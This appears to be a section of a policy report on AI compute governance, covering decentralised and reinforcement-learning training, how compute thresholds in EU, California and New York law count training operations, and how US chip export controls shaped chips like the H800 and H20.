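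Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, describes a larger model, Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. Anyone could join the training run without prior approval. About 20 participants contributed eight B200s each, for a total of about 160 chips, roughly a third as many as in the modest 504-chip cluster described earlier. Clark considers the result comparable to a standard model of 2023 or 2024.

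In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest frontier models. The compute used in internet runs had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. But the later Covenant-72B run falls within that same FLOP range, so growth may have slowed since.

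Epoch AI thinks bandwidth will be less of an obstacle than assembling enough chips. It uses Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, as one guide to what is possible. At its peak, the project's computers could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, though Kryś and colleagues caution that its workload was very different from AI training. Bitcoin provides a higher estimate, since the equipment behind it cost about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data centre capable of a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A network on the scale of Folding@home could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but not the American figure of 10^26, and one on the scale of Bitcoin could pass both.

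### Why reinforcement learning tolerates distance

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The model writes many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning has a stage in which chips only generate text.

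Those chips download the current model, generate answers, and send back the text and scores, so they do not need to exchange gradients. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, whereas the gradients of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes. The chips also need less memory, because running a model takes about two bytes per parameter, compared with 16 for training it. Kryś and colleagues give the example of an Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, which can run the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 if each parameter takes up less than a byte.

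Downloading the model is the slow part. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes about eight and a half minutes to download over a 1 Gbit/s connection. Machines can keep generating answers while the new version downloads, because training still works when the answers come from a version a few updates old, often two to five.

How much of the work can be done elsewhere depends on whether one counts operations or chip-hours. Kryś and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can involve a thousand forward passes for each backward pass, because generation needs a separate forward pass for every token, while one backward pass can cover the whole answer. The backward pass still takes more FLOP than the forward passes, as in pretraining. But generation takes more chip-hours, as Epoch AI points out, because memory bandwidth limits its speed. A large share of the chips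 can therefore be far from the rest, even if they perform a smaller share of the operations.

The largest example so far is Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines across the internet wrote answers to problems, using four times as much computing as the machines that updated the model. The ratio was this high partly because the system discarded problems on which all the answers scored the same, as the model could learn nothing from them. Later tests raised doubts about whether the finished model was better than the original, though Kryś and colleagues say the distance between machines may not be the cause. Prime Intellect used a centralised cluster for its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3.

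### Has co-location stopped mattering?

The argument that the chips need not be in one place depends on four premises: every site can hold a full copy of the model, infrequent exchanges between sites reduce efficiency only slightly, this loss stays small when there are many groups of chips, and results from small models carry over to frontier models.

A company can easily meet the memory requirement, but an individual would find it very hard. A trillion-parameter model needs about 16 terabytes of memory during training, which is as much as 200 H100s have. If the full run takes 35,000 H100s, memory alone limits it to about 175 groups. DiLoCo also has to store a second copy of the parameters and the outer optimiser's record, although the streaming version can keep nearly all of this in the servers' ordinary memory. Contributors with smaller machines would have to split the model between them.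 Pluralis Research has done this for a model with 8 billion parameters, by compressing the intermediate results sent between machines by up to 100 times.

DiLoCo's inefficiency is easier to judge when expressed as extra computing. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.095. Computing grows with the square of the number of parameters, because they increase the number of tokens in proportion. Lowering loss by 0.1% therefore takes about 2% more computing. With four groups and 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo's gap of 0.3% is equivalent to about 6% more operations, which is a small increase if it avoids the need for a single giant site. With eight groups and 2.4 billion parameters, the gap of 1.1% is equivalent to about 25% more.

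Nobody has tested training across thousands of groups at a useful scale. Epoch AI estimates from the same experiments that splitting a run across eight groups multiplies the operations needed by 1.5 on average. If every further eightfold increase multiplied them by 1.5 again, 10,000 groups would need six times as many operations as a centralised run. This extrapolates from eight groups to 10,000, so the true factor could be much higher or lower. Because of the lost efficiency, 10^26 FLOP spread over many groups would produce a weaker model than 10^26 FLOP in one cluster, so operation counts for the two kinds of run are not directly comparable.

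The largest of these direct comparisons between DiLoCo and ordinary training, at 3 × 10^22 FLOP, used a model with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Training Grok 4 took about 17,000 times as much compute. The penalty has tended to shrink as models grow, but with four groups it was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. Google may have unpublished results from larger models.

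The argument is therefore strong for a company with a few large sites and weak for thousands of small contributors. Even for the company, it applies only between groups of chips. Within each group, the chips still exchange data at every step and need the same fast links as any other cluster.

### What this means for oversight

Some researchers conclude that oversight tied to individual sites is becoming less effective. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that training over the internet will stay far behind the frontier. A rule that regulators can enforce only at large data centres would not reach models trained over the internet. Kryś and colleagues add that a fully decentralised run would be harder to detect and might have no operator whom a government could order to shut it down. They recommend better monitoring by cloud companies and more research on detection,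 which they say is not advancing fast enough.

Others think frontier training will remain easy to detect. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own data centres with enough computing power, even when several sites are combined. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. The sites would still be too big to hide, as would the construction of fibre routes between them.

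Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan supports this view. Its smallest site would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 110,000 chips. That site alone would exceed the capacity threshold in Biden's executive order, which applied to clusters in a single data centre. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any improvement that smaller projects discover. Low-communication training lets developers spread chips across sites but doesn't reduce the number they need, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant.

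These views concern runs of different sizes, so they conflict less than they seem to. A frontier run still needs hundreds of thousands of chips under one owner, and a regulator can find it by adding up the chips at all of the owner's sites. Smaller runs are harder to observe, and they can matter legally without reaching the frontier. Training over the internet needs to grow only 17-fold from 6 × 10^23 FLOP to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25, which would take about a year at the earlier rate of growth.

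Reinforcement learning could make even frontier training harder to monitor. Transformer notes that it needs less communication between chips, and so might not require the large sites and fibre routes that make training easy to monitor today. The machines that update the model would still have to be in a well-connected cluster, but the rest could be anywhere with enough memory to run the model, including data centres that companies built to serve their customers.

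## Does a limit on training operations need fungible compute?

A developer can split a training run across several sites and several kinds of chip, and the run still has one total number of operations. Model thresholds apply to that total, so all operations can count equally even if the chips could not replace one another, as long as the total is a good enough guide to the finished model.

### The thresholds in law

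The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as amended up to 27 July 2026, still gives that figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a figure ten times higher to define a "frontier model".

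| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training total | Over 10^25 floating-point operations | Over 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Over 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| Stages that count | All activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | As in California |
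| Other tests | Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the figure | Extra duties for developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Extra duties for developers above a revenue limit |

The list of stages for California comes from the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and the revenue figure comes from the legislative tracker BillTrack50. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

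New York's law as first signed had a more elaborate test, covering models above 10^26 operations only if the computing also cost more than $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California on which models the law covers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment also replaced compute with revenue as the test for which developers are large.

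Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The American definitions include integer operations, but the EU's does not mention them. Read literally, the EU threshold would not cover a model trained entirely in integer arithmetic. Large models are mostly trained in floating-point formats, so the difference has probably had little effect so far.

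### Why such a rule can ignore hardware

The argument for leaving hardware out of a model threshold has three premises:

1. Models trained with more FLOP tend to be more capable.
2. An operation adds about as much to a model whichever chip performs it, and wherever that chip is.
3. Developers or regulators can measure the total accurately enough.

If all three hold, a regulator can pick out the most capable models by their totals without asking what hardware produced them.

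Only the premise about equal contributions concerns fungibility, and it needs compute to be fungible only for accounting. It does not require that one set of chips can replace another. A developer with 35,000 H100s at one site can train a trillion-parameter model in about 100 days, while the owners of 35,000 H100s scattered across thousands of homes probably could not train it. This difference is not a problem for a model threshold, because the threshold applies only to training runs that actually happen. Similarly, a law can require every vehicle to have a safety inspection after 100,000 kilometres without assuming that a small car can pull a lorry's load.

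### Measuring the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers count training operations from either the model's architecture or hardware records. The first method requires no knowledge of the chips, but the second depends on their utilisation.

Suppose a company trains a model on 5,000 H100s for 50 days. At full speed the chips would perform 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If an analyst assumes 50% utilisation, as the Commission does in its examples, the estimate is 1.07 × 10^25 and the model is above the EU threshold. If the analyst assumes 20% instead, the estimate is 4.3 × 10^24, less than half the threshold.

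The architecture method can settle the matter. If the model has 100 billion parameters and the company trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 28%. The company knows the parameter and token counts, but an outsider often knows neither and has to estimate the total from the hardware.

An estimate that assumes 50% utilisation stays within the Commission's 30% margin of error only if actual utilisation is between 35% and 65%. Some of the developers mentioned earlier reported utilisation of about 21%.

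Using different chips in one run adds a smaller error. The Commission tells developers to average the chips' peak speeds, weighted by the number of each. For 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation and 1,000 A100s at 20%, the average peak is about 650 trillion FLOP/s and the average utilisation is 30%, so the estimated total speed is 3.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The true speed is 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The estimate is 15% too low because the faster chips also had higher utilisation, but this is within the permitted margin. A developer can avoid the error by calculating the operations for each kind of chip separately.

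Hardware therefore matters for checking the total but not for defining it. The premise about measurement holds well for developers who keep good records but less well for outsiders who have only a log of chip-hours.

### Which computation counts as training

It is harder to decide where training begins and ends. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data written by another model or an earlier version of the same one. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

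The answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning are also private generated data, so the same rule presumably covers them. They can decide whether a model crosses the line. Take a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, which comes to 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In reinforcement learning it writes 2 trillion tokens of answers, and the developer trains it on half of them. Generating text takes two operations per parameter per token, and training takes six:

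generation: 2 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^23 FLOP

training: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 1.03 × 10^25. Without the generated answers it would be 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

Generation also makes hardware estimates less reliable, because chips often run at a small fraction of their peak speed when generating text. At 5% utilisation, the 4 × 10^23 FLOP of generation would take about 2.2 million H100-hours. An analyst who saw those hours in a log and assumed 50% utilisation would estimate 4 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times too many.

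The Commission also lists computing that developers may leave out. It includes:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing the finished model
- training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning
- training a parent model used in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one

These exclusions are practical, but they mean that models with equal totals may have taken very different amounts of compute to develop. For example, a developer that publishes its synthetic data no longer has to count the compute used to generate it.

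Distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and 300 billion active parameters. The parent generates a trillion tokens of training data, which takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then trains a smaller model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the parent's, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total for the smaller model is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, under a quarter of the EU threshold, though the model may have learned much of what the parent can do. A&O Shearman reports that the first version of New York's act covered models distilled from frontier models at a compute cost of more than $5 million. That clause would have covered some such models, but the final act follows California's definition.

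Developers may also leave out research whose benefit comes "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training method. Such research can use a lot of compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, puts spending on compute and infrastructure at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP, at about $166 million, would cost less than 2% of that. Much of the rest presumably went on serving customers, but some went on experiments, through which a company learns to train a better model with the same total number of training operations.

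The exclusion will also become harder to apply as AI systems take over more of the research. If an AI agent runs a thousand experiments and uses the results to redesign the next model's training, it is unclear whether any human has learnt the lesson.

### Whether every operation contributes equally

The evidence so far suggests that differences in hardware only slightly weaken the premise that operations contribute equally. In the experiments described earlier, 4-bit training needed 5% to 20% more operations, and splitting a small model's training between eight groups of chips needed about 25% more. Only the sixfold increase extrapolated for 10,000 groups would make a large difference to a threshold.

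All three penalties also make a model slightly weaker than its total training operations suggest, as when it is trained in 4 bits or across many sites. The rule may therefore cover a few models that are less capable than lawmakers had in mind.

The EU lets a developer give the European Commission evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and a promise of safeguards is not enough. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end.

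### If every developer used the same chips

If a government required everyone to train on H100s, in one building, using 16-bit numbers, every operation would be identical, but two models trained with the same number of operations could still differ greatly.

Two examples in the European Commission's guidelines show how a smaller model can exceed a compute threshold that a larger one does not. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. Model A, the small language model from the earlier example, has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Model C has only 600 million parameters but exceeds it at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many as Model A.

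Model A is probably the better of the two. Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted this formula to several hundred training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / parameters^0.34 + 410.7 / tokens^0.28

The formula predicts a loss of about 2.04 for Model A and 2.18 for Model C. It is old and both models lie outside the range of its data, so the exact values mean little. But Model C is so small that extra data helps it less and less. Its developer may have accepted this because a small model is cheap to run.

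A model's purpose also matters. The Commission says a model trained only to play chess or predict the weather is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

### Hooker's objections and the filter defence

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made a broad case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One example was Falcon-180B, a 2023 model that Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the six-operations formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training the Llama model took about 7 × 10^23, about a fifth as much.

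Hooker argues that several developments can break the link between FLOP and capability. Developers can clean their data, fine-tune on better examples, or distil a larger model. They can also let a finished model use tools or do more computation for each answer. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens, and about a hundred times as many if it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The extra reasoning may let the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't, but it doesn't change the model's training total.

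Hooker also pointed out that scaling laws predict a model's average error much better than they predict when a particular ability will appear. A legislator therefore cannot use a scaling law to choose between a threshold of 10^25 and one of 10^26 operations. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

None of this depends on differences between chips. Heim and Koessler had already accepted much of it in a paper that first appeared two months earlier, so they defended a threshold only as a first filter. They argued that compute alone should not determine what safety measures a developer must take, and that models above the threshold should be tested for what they can do. They also expected regulators to revise thresholds over time and add other measures.

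This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since a false alarm leads only to some testing and paperwork. It is a weaker answer when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because nobody has to test it. The EU can designate such a model individually, but officials have to find out about it first. Whether the filter works therefore depends mainly on how many highly capable models fall below the threshold.

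### How well FLOP has tracked capability since

Small, efficient models were still far behind the frontier in 2024, even though one of them, Llama 3 8B, had beaten an older large model. The evidence from 2026 is a more serious problem for thresholds, because some frontier models were trained with fewer operations than the American threshold.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), some of these models advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, at least five times as much as any of these models.

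In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that McCandlish has confirmed that the figures include training after pretraining, so uncounted reinforcement learning does not explain the low totals. A reply to the post adds that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26, since the statement covers only most of the year's releases.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to advertise efficient training. But McCandlish also argued for a rule that would cover more of the company's models. Anthropic supported SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and since June has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

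The disclosure has a direct legal consequence because New York's law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *The RAISE Act*). A company that has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer, but its models below that threshold are not frontier models, however capable they are.

OpenAI's data are less clear. The company has published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the research organisation METR, finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

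Whether extra compute could explain the faster improvement in loss depends on how quickly OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing before. Over a modest range, loss falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, matching the new rate through compute alone would have taken more than a thousandfold increase in nine months, which is impossible. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, about a ninefold increase would have been enough. OpenAI has not said which growth rate is closer to its own, so we can't tell from its loss figures how much of the improvement came from algorithms.

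Pretraining may well have grown slowly in the earlier years, when OpenAI was improving its models in other ways. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which does not affect pretraining loss, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A FLOP total includes reinforcement learning, so the comparison is a weaker objection to FLOP thresholds than to limits based on pretraining alone. But an operation may improve capability by very different amounts in the two stages, and a threshold counts operations in both stages equally.

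More FLOP therefore still means more capability for one developer using one method, but the relationship is much weaker across companies and years. Two models trained in the same way with the same total FLOP should have similar abilities, even if they were trained on different chips. A model from 2026 may need only a fraction of the FLOP that a model from 2023 needed for the same abilities.

### Should the figure go up or down?

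Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how quickly that fraction shrinks. From models released between 2012 and 2023, they calculated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. If that pace continued, the equivalent of a threshold after m months would be:

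equivalent FLOP = original threshold × 2^(−m/8)

EU legislators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in late 2023. Three years later, a developer could match the performance of a 2023 model trained at that threshold with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP (range 7 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24).

This seems to call for a lower threshold, but most of the pressure in Europe has been to raise it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi,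 2026) reported that by April the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

The two sides want the threshold to do different things. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced models has to rise as the field spends more on training. The EU's definition targets such models, and the European Commission says the required level of capability will change over time. A threshold meant to catch every model that can do a certain kind of harm, such as helping with a serious cyberattack, has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

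Anthropic's figures cast doubt even on the case for raising the threshold. If the Commission had raised it to 10^26, the presumption would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced models in the world.

A lower threshold would cover more organisations. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, which many more organisations can afford than the 29,000 needed for 10^26. A run of 4 × 10^23 FLOP would take about 115 H100s for the same period. A threshold that low would cover universities and small firms, which compute thresholds were meant to spare.

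A revenue test can spare small developers instead, so California or New York could lower the figure without burdening them. But it would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model efficiently. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that AI companies of every size would have to follow, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

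## What happened when rules counted bandwidth, memory and cluster size

Differences in hardware matter more for a capacity rule than for a model threshold, because a capacity rule depends on what a particular chip or cluster could do. American officials have often recognised this. Since 2022 they have used rules that measure not only arithmetic speed but also the speed of a chip's links, its performance per square millimetre, its memory bandwidth and the network between machines.

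### Speed and links: the 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted AI chips as a class in October 2022. Under its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it passed two tests at once:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, was 4,800 or more.
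- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions and all its connections except those to memory.

The bureau's own example is that 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 600 trillion 8-bit ones both come to exactly 4,800. In 2023 it tightened the definition and named the result total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

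The calculation uses peak speed without sparsity, in whichever number format gives the highest result. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824, and an H20 has a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368.

TPP weights each operation by the length of its numbers, so a 4-bit operation counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one, whereas the European Commission counts the two equally. The American method is convenient for rating chips, because most of them double in speed when the numbers are half as long, so their TPP is about the same in every format. But it probably undervalues short formats for training. In the AMD experiments described earlier, a 4-bit operation was worth between 0.83 and 0.95 of a 16-bit one. A chip that reaches a given TPP in 4 bits could therefore do well over twice as much training as one that reaches it only in 16 bits.

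The 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that met both tests, so it spared fast chips with slow links, such as graphics cards for games. It also let Nvidia keep selling to China by slowing its chips' links. The A100 met both tests, with a TPP of 4,992 and an NVLink speed of 600 GB/s, so Nvidia reduced the NVLink speed to 400 GB/s and sold the result as the A800. In 2023 it cut the H100's NVLink speed from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s and called the new chip the H800. The H800's connection to the rest of the server added another 128 GB/s, for a total of about 530 GB/s. Its arithmetic speed and memory were the same as the H100's.

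The rule also covered chips that customers could reprogram to have faster links, so Nvidia had to make the reduction permanent. But the rule did little to restrict the network between servers. When a commenter asked about routers and switches, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had never intended the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment. A Chinese company could still give every H800 the same 400 Gbit/s network connection that an H100 normally has.

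The slower links mattered most for tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix among the chips in a server. In a dense model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, split eight ways, each chip does about 2.4 billion operations per token in each layer, which take 6 microseconds at 40% of peak speed. It also sends about 230 kilobytes to its neighbours, which takes 0.5 microseconds over an H100's links and 1.15 over an H800's. Even if the chips did no arithmetic while the data travelled, H800s would take only about 10% longer than H100s. For a model half as wide, they would take about 18% longer, because halving the width cuts the arithmetic to a quarter but the data only to a half.

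These are modest penalties for a rule meant to keep China from training advanced models. Link speed does limit training, but a threshold of 600 GB/s left the H800 with links fast enough to train such models.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on the 2022 rule. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, which differ from H100s mainly in the chip-to-chip bandwidth that the rule restricted. Pretraining took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days, and later stages brought the total to 2.79 million. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

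DeepSeek published several design choices that reduced communication or hid its cost:

- It used no tensor parallelism in training. In a later paper on the model's hardware, DeepSeek attributes this to the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth.
- V3 sends each token to eight of the 256 experts in a layer. DeepSeek allowed those eight to sit on no more than four servers. Each token crossed the network once per server, and NVLink carried it to the right chips inside.
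- Tokens travelled to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.
- A schedule called DualPipe made the chips compute on one piece of the batch while exchanging data for another. Without it, communication would have taken about as long as the computing.

The savings are easy to calculate. A token's intermediate result in V3 is a list of 7,168 numbers. Sending it to eight servers in 16 bits would mean moving 115 kilobytes per layer. Sending it to four servers in 8 bits takes 29 kilobytes, a quarter as much. (The results came back from the experts in 16 bits, so the saving on the return journey was smaller.)

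V3 can be read as evidence that the link limit failed. DeepSeek trained the model on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rule, yet it matched leading American models of the time, such as GPT-4o, on many benchmarks.

The other reading is that the limit forced DeepSeek to do extra engineering and made its training less efficient. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 blocks of processing cores on each chip to manage communication. V3's training ran at about 340 trillion useful operations per second per chip, compared with 376 to 425 trillion for Meta, calculated from its 38–43% utilisation on H100s. DeepSeek was 10% to 20% slower even though it did most of its multiplications in the faster 8-bit format.

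But neither figure isolates the effect of the rule. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and Llama is dense, so V3 would have needed more communication on any hardware. Most of DeepSeek's techniques reduce traffic between servers, which the rule didn't restrict, and they would help on H100s too. Nobody trained V3 on H100s for comparison. If all 20 of those blocks could have done arithmetic instead, the chips would have been at most 18% faster. The evidence fits a slowdown of perhaps 10% or 20%, which a company could make up by running the same chips for another week or so.

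A limit on the number of chips was probably a greater constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, not money. By then BIS had also banned the H800.

Moonshot AI also used H800s to train Kimi K2, a 2025 model with 32 billion active parameters, nearly two years after sales of the chips had stopped. Pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than V3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24, three times as much as V3 but a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Chinese companies that have published their figures seem to have trained good models with modest amounts of compute. Anthropic's recent disclosure shows that a model trained with a modest amount isn't always far behind.

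China's domestic chips have been a partial substitute. In 2025 Huawei reported training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips at 30% utilisation, which is within the normal range. The same year, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems, and returned to Nvidia chips for training while using Huawei's for inference.

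### Speed and density: the 2023 rule

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test from its main chip control. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the test, but the control's new wording does not contain it. BIS said it widened the control because chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to Export Compliance Daily. The H800 and A800 both had a TPP above 4,800, so they now needed a licence however slow their links were.

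Commenters had complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an operation, and the bureau agreed that the old measure was ambiguous. TPP counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, in line with common practice.

TPP alone would have left a gap for small chips. Suppose a company cut the H100's design into quarters. Each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit of 4,800, but four of them together would equal an H100 in arithmetic speed. BIS therefore added a second measure:

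performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only the parts of the chip made with modern transistors. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,824 / 814 ≈ 19.4. A quarter of an H100 would have the same density.

| | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tier | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper tier | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower tier | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
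| Lower tier | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Chips in the upper tier needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for China. For the lower tier, exporters could instead notify the government in advance and ship if it did not object. The rule covered chips not sold for data centres only if their TPP was 4,800 or more. Because the rule had no link test, this limit still caught the RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia soon sold a slower version in China with a TPP of about 4,700.

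Nvidia responded with the H20 for data centres. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the lower-tier limit of 2,400. Spread over 814 square millimetres of silicon, the same area as the H100's, that gives a density of 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. Nvidia no longer had any reason to slow the links, so it gave the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s.

The H800 kept the H100's full arithmetic speed but had slower links between chips, while the H20 has full-speed links but only 15% of the arithmetic speed. The 2023 rule therefore limited training much more effectively than the earlier one, since matching one H100 takes nearly seven H20s but little more than one H800. But the H20 has more memory and memory bandwidth than the H100, so it remained a very good chip for inference, which became more important once companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

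### Memory: 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, BIS restricted memory with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. The rule required a licence to export HBM to China if its bandwidth exceeded 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, delivers 819 GB/s from little more than a square centimetre, or around 7 GB/s per square millimetre.

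The control on high-bandwidth memory stacks sold separately made it harder for Huawei and other Chinese designers to build their own AI chips. But it did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of the same kind of memory.

The H20 lost its exemption four months later, on 9 April 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The Financial Times reported that Intel had told its Chinese customers the limits were 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for links, or 1,700 GB/s for both together. The H20's memory runs at 4,000 GB/s, far above the limit. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and orders that it could no longer use.

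The 1,400 GB/s limit on memory bandwidth again gave chip designers a number to aim for. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing the RTX 6000D for China, with cheaper memory that runs at 1,398 GB/s.

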